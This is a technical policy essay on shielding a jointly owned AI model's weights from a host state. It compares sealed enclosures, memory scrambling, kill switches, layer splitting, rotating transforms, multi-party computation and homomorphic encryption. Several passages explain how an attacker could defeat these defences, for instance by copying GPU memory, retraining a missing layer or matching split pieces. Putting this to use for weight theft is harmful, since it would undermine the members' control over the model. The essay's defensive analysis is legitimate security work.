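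Repairs would be awkward, because opening an enclosure wipes the machine. Rubin racks use trays without cables, so engineers could seal each tray separately and replace it whole. Power and cooling still have to pass through the walls, and every opening is a place to attack. The host should not make the enclosures or keep spares, which it could use to practise defeating the sensors.

A good enclosure protects against a host state better than the other defences here, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates show that it is also the least ready.

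### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* is a software defence that tries to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Jain and colleagues point out that standard software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone with only the raw bytes can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape it has.

CloakLM disrupts this by controlling traffic on the link between the main processor and the GPU to slow extraction, shuffling weights within and between layers, and scattering the memory blocks that hold them. Approved software can still find the weights through the GPU's address tables. In tests with LLaMA and Qwen models, Jain and colleagues found that the models ran at nearly normal speed and that the scrambling strongly resisted both eavesdropping on the link and copying of HBM.

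CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It does not try to stop an attacker who controls the firmware or the operating system, or who can read the address tables. A host state could well be such an attacker. GPUs keep the address tables in their own memory, which is how some of the Rowhammer attacks corrupted them. A complete copy of HBM would therefore probably include the tables needed to put the weights back in order.

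CloakLM is more useful against someone who gets only part of the memory. It reduces speed only slightly and can run alongside confidential mode, so a project could reasonably add it without relying on it.

### Kill switches and member-owned GPUs

Forethought's kill switches are meant for a host that seizes the data centres openly. If another founder cuts the power in time, the decrypted weights are lost and the host has only encrypted checkpoints. There may be little time to do this, because someone who can read the weights could copy 1,000 gigabytes to disks in about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. A host that had planned the seizure would copy the weights before sending in soldiers.

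Even if the host had already stolen the weights, the switch could still deprive it of computing power by destroying the chips. Four GPUs can run one copy of a model, but doing the work of thousands of experts takes a large data centre. The loss would therefore hurt the host unless it had enough other GPUs outside the project, as the United States probably would.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The project could instead put the switch in the power supply, where it would turn the machines off when the members' latest signed approval expired. The host could still rewire the power supply unless it was also inside the sealed enclosure. Anyone who stole control of the switch could shut down the whole project, so the switch should cut the power but leave the chips intact.

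Forethought's milder variant, in which each founder can destroy only its own GPUs, would do less. If the founders owned GPUs in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller founders would together own 22% of them. If those eight destroyed all their GPUs, the United States would still have the other 78% and thousands of working copies of the model.

Owning GPUs would give the members more control if they also decided which GPUs hold each part of the model. Suppose four states each own the GPUs that hold a different quarter of the weights in every copy. Any one of them could stop all the copies by destroying its GPUs, provided the surviving machines had not kept the data key and could not reload the missing quarter. But if each owner had a 5% chance per year of doing this for a bad reason, the project would have about a 19% chance per year of losing a quarter of its GPUs this way. The host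 could also still try to read all four quarters before any were destroyed, because all the GPUs would be in its building.

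## Designs in which no one holds the whole model

A host state can take a running model because all the weights are in its data centre. The members could instead split the model between countries, or compute on shares or encryptions of the weights so that the weights never appear in any machine's memory. Splitting the model keeps it fast but gives each holder a readable part. Computing on hidden weights avoids this, but even a small language model then takes seconds or minutes to produce each word.

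### Splitting the model by layers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. Martic and colleagues proposed giving different layers to different parties. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, they train the model together as follows:

1. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends Bob the results, called activations.
2. Bob runs the activations through his layers and measures the error in the output.
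3. Bob works backwards through his layers and sends Alice the gradients, which show how changes in her activations would affect the error.
4. Alice finishes the backward calculation, and both adjust their own weights.

Running the finished model takes only the forward half of this exchange. Either party can stop it by refusing to take part.

Bob never sees Alice's layer, but he could try to train a replacement. Martic and colleagues called this model completion and measured its hardness as a fraction:

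hardness = training steps needed to restore the model's performance ÷ training steps originally needed to reach it

The fraction is for an attacker who uses the fastest retraining method available and has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. A hardness of 1 means that recovering the missing weights is as hard as training the whole model from scratch.

To estimate it, they trained several models, replaced one part of each with random numbers, and retrained. The table gives median results for the better of the retraining methods they tried.

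| Model | Task | Missing part | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising objects in photos | Any one of seven layers | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| ResNet50 | Recognising objects in photos | Any one of the parts tested | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| A3C | Atari games | First layer | 0.66 |
| A3C | Atari games | Output that estimates the score to come | 0.11 |
| Rainbow | Atari games | Any one of the first three layers | 0.70 to 0.71 |
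| IMPALA | 3D games | Any one of five layers | 0.39 to 0.51 |

The type and location of the missing layer mattered more than its size. One AlexNet layer has 480 times as many weights as the first layer, but the two were almost equally hard to replace. In A3C, the first layer was the hardest to replace, although it has only 8,192 weights. A later layer with 1.2 million weights had a hardness of 0.33.

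Game-playing agents were generally harder to repair because they learn from their own play, and a damaged agent has to explore the game again. When the attacker had recordings of the trained Rainbow agent's play, the hardness fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

These figures probably overstate the protection. Martic and colleagues expected much faster retraining methods to exist, and one of their results supports this. The hardness of regaining 90% of AlexNet's original improvement was exactly 0.5 for every layer. The researchers had first reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, after 60,000 steps in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. That ratio is also 0.5, which suggests that the hardness reflects their learning rate schedule as much as the missing layer. An attacker who accepts a smaller improvement also needs much less retraining.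 Regaining 80% of ResNet50's improvement took at most 8% of the original training.

A state could afford these costs. If the original training cost $2 billion, a repair with a hardness of 0.4 would cost $800 million. Members who hold the layers on both sides of a missing piece could probably repair the model for less, because they could record the piece's inputs and outputs, then train a substitute to imitate it.

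Splitting by layers also works poorly with a quorum. If each of nine states holds a different ninth of the model, any one of them can stop it from running. To let any six run it, the states would need the same arrangement as for the padlocks, with the model split into 126 pieces and each piece held by four states. Each state would then hold 44% of the model, and any five together would lack only one of the 126 pieces.

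### Pieces that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models*, which Pluralis Research presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, addresses a different weakness. When many participants train a model over the internet, each holding one piece, a thief could join repeatedly under different names, copying a new piece each time until they had the whole model. The remedy is to keep changing the pieces so that those copied at different times don't work together.

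Suppose one holder's piece ends by multiplying by a matrix V, and the next holder's piece begins by multiplying by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the first holder picks a random matrix T that has an inverse and shares it with the second. They change their weights and delete T:

V becomes V × T, and U becomes T⁻¹ × U

The new product is V × T × T⁻¹ × U, which equals V × U, so the model's output stays the same.

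With single numbers instead of matrices, let V be 3 and U be 5, so their product is 15. If T is 2, the holders have 6 and 2.5. If the next T is 4, they have 24 and 0.625. Both pairs still multiply to 15, but a thief who took the 6 from the first holder before the second change and the 0.625 from the second holder after it gets 3.75.

To match the pieces, the thief needs the product of all the matrices the holders used in between. In a model that passes 2,048 numbers from layer to layer, each matrix has more than four million entries. But a holder sees the latest T and can therefore match pieces taken one step apart, so new participants must wait two steps before receiving a piece.

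Language models are harder to steal because their residual connections, which carry numbers past each block of layers, tie every piece to both of its neighbours. A thief therefore needs all the pieces from within three consecutive steps.

Pluralis applied 10,000 transforms to models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers, the models predicted text as well as before. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors eventually made them useless, unless each holder kept a more precise copy of its piece on disk and applied the transforms to that. A transform every 30 seconds made the 1-billion-parameter model take 3% longer to run and use 10% more GPU memory. At that rate, 10,000 transforms cover three and a half days.

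In training runs with versions of GPT-2, an older language model, the transforms added 1.6% to the training time and did not affect the result. Pluralis used the Muon optimiser. The more common Adam would not work because it stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to transform them.

Pluralis also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces by further training. A 1-billion-parameter model assembled from such pieces performed about as badly as one with random weights. Training it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and a higher standard took about 80%.

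### When the holders are states

The design assumes that each attacker controls a small share of the machines and that the system assigns pieces at random. Suppose there are 20 pieces, with ten copies of each. By Pluralis's formula, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has less than one chance in a trillion trillion of collecting a matching set during a million transforms, which take nearly a year. But under Forethought's plan, half the computing capacity would be in the United States. With random assignment, the United States would have a 98% chance of holding at least one copy of every piece at any given moment. The members would have to assign the pieces deliberately so that no host ever had a full set.

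Even then, the transforms would not stop a state from using a piece it had seized. The state's own piece is always up to date, so it fits any piece the state takes from a neighbour that day. Two colluding states can also get matching pieces by saving them at the same time.

A state might also match pieces from different dates. If the same text goes through the model on both dates, the activations at a boundary differ only by the missing matrix, and ordinary algebra recovers it. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this takes at least 2,048 tokens. Pluralis considers the attack impractical because participants can't control which inputs reach them and the system can detect anyone who sends false activations. But a member state that also uses the model could submit the same document twice. With only a few copies of the model running, the document would probably pass through the right machines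 both times.

The transforms still help against a spy who steals one state's piece in March and another's in June. Refreshing the shares of a key protects against the same kind of theft and has the same weakness. If a holder secretly keeps old versions of its piece, the piece stolen in March becomes usable again.

Pluralis tested all this in simulations on single machines. It acknowledges that when nobody has the whole model, nobody can inspect the weights for safety problems. The members could still test the model by asking it questions, but researchers would need every holder's cooperation to study its inner workings.

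Distance also slows down any model split between countries. If nine sites are on average 70 milliseconds apart, each token takes about 0.6 seconds to go round them all, and a 500-token answer takes more than five minutes. The sites can handle many conversations at once, so each user waits longer but little computing power is wasted.

### Multiplying shared weights

In secure multi-party computation, the parties work on shares of every weight. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder and uses a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The parties receive shares of all three in advance.

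To multiply a weight x by an input y, the parties publish x − a and y − b. They then use a formula that Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, give for two parties:

xy = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)

Suppose the weight is 3 and the input is 5. All numbers below are modulo 31.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum |
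|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Input y | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| Random a | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Random b | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Product c | 10 | 24 | 3 |
| x − a, published | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| y − b, published | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Share of the result | 17 | 29 | 15 |

Party 1 computes 10 + 22 × 25 + 28 × 4 + 22 × 28, which is 17 modulo 31. Party 2 leaves out the last term and gets 29. The published numbers reveal nothing about 3 or 5 because a and b are random and the parties never use them again. The method also works with Shamir shares, so any six of nine states could run a model, but any group of five would learn nothing about its weights.

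A dealer that creates the triples knows a, so it can work out the weight if it sees x − a. The states could instead generate the triples jointly, but this takes much more computation.

Language models also contain steps other than addition and multiplication, such as comparing two numbers. The fastest systems handle these with one-time keys prepared in advance. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model between two parties with one GPU each. Processing 64 tokens to produce one new token took 8.9 seconds and used up 134 gigabytes of keys. The same run with an 8-billion-parameter model took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 gigabytes.

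These times don't show how long queries would take in a joint project, because the parties in *FuseFSS* normally know the weights and hide only the user's text. Ma and colleagues also assume that both parties follow the protocol and don't collude. A state might well cheat, and protection against cheating takes more resources. For BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, Xue and colleagues put the one-time material at 37.6 gigabytes per query with this protection and 17.1 gigabytes without it. They propose generating the keys in a trusted circuit beside the GPU instead, which would be faster but does not protect against physical attacks, so the host state would again be the main danger.

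### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, a single machine does all the computation. A toy version uses a secret number, 1,001, as the key. The key holder encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key to it. The weight 3 could become 3 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,010, and the input 5 could become 5 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,009. The machine multiplies these and gets 28,103,090. The key holder divides that by 1,001, and the remainder is 15, which is 3 × 5.

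The toy scheme is easy to break, because someone who knows what a few encrypted numbers contain can work out the key. Real schemes add a small random error to each number, as lattice encryption does. In CKKS, the scheme most often used for language models, an encrypted number can be multiplied only a limited number of times. The machine must then run a slow operation called bootstrapping before it can continue.

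In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running all 32 layers of such a model on a single H100. Both systems encrypt the user's text but leave the weights readable on the server, so neither would stop a host state from taking them. Encrypting the weights as well would make each multiplication require more computation.

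In a joint project, the host would compute with encrypted weights and send the encrypted answer to the other members, who would decrypt it by threshold decryption. Each use of the model would then need a quorum, as Martic and colleagues wanted. But the weights and the answers would be encrypted under the same key, so the host could get the members to decrypt some of the weights by sending them as an answer. It could also disguise them, because this kind of encryption has to let the host alter encrypted numbers. The members would need a proof that the host had run the approved calculation, which would add to the computation.

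### The cost for large models

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data. The largest model that any of them had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, and that record dates from 2024. They projected the time per token for larger models from published measurements:

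| Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters, measured | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with one-time keys, not counting key delivery | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties with shares | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties using both shares and encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

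An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these methods are between a thousand and several hundred thousand times slower. With homomorphic encryption, processing 32 queries together reduces the time for a model of that size to 7.6 minutes per token. Even at six minutes per token, a 500-token answer from the largest model would take more than two days.

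The three-party row, for a system called PUMA, is the closest to a joint project's needs because three servers hold shares of the weights. In most two-party systems, the model's owner has all the weights, and the cryptography hides them only from the user. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, and most involve two or three parties, so the overhead for nine rival states remains largely unmeasured.

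Adding GPUs would not remove the delay, because the parties also have to exchange data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das, Azad and Saxena project that the methods that use shares would exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 14 to 46 seconds.

These overheads are for running a model that has already been trained. If the members trained it in the ordinary way, whoever hosted the training could have copied the weights before anyone divided or encrypted them.

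### Comparing the designs

The table below compares the designs for nine states. In the first two rows, each state holds a different ninth of the model. The designs in the last two rows use a six-of-nine quorum.

| Design | Speed | What five colluding members get | What six colluding members get | Effect of one member leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model splitting | Nearly normal, plus network delays | Five ninths of the weights | Six ninths of the weights | The model stops |
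| Splitting with transforms | A few per cent slower than splitting | Five ninths, if saved at the same time | Six ninths, if saved at the same time | The model stops |
| Multi-party computation | Thousands of times slower | Nothing | The whole model | None, while six remain |
| Homomorphic encryption | Thousands of times slower | Nothing | The whole model, if they have the encrypted weights | None, unless it is the host |

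Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption would enforce the quorum the members want, but no large model can yet run usefully this way. These methods might suit a small model that answers a few very sensitive questions.

Splitting the model is more practical, probably between two sites rather than nine. The United States could hold the first half of the layers and its partners the second. Each token would need a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes about 80 milliseconds and would add 40 seconds to a 500-token answer. Training would need a link that carries about 0.7 terabits per second each way, if the model passes 16,384 two-byte numbers per token between the halves and trains on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days.

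The partners could also store a copy of the American half, encrypted under the six-of-nine project key. If the United States seized its data centres, it would have only half the model, while six of its partners could decrypt their copy and run the whole model. The United States could still train a replacement for the missing half. If that took 40% of the original computation, training would take about 72 days with half of the project's computing capacity, and less if the United States had saved the activations and answers from earlier use.
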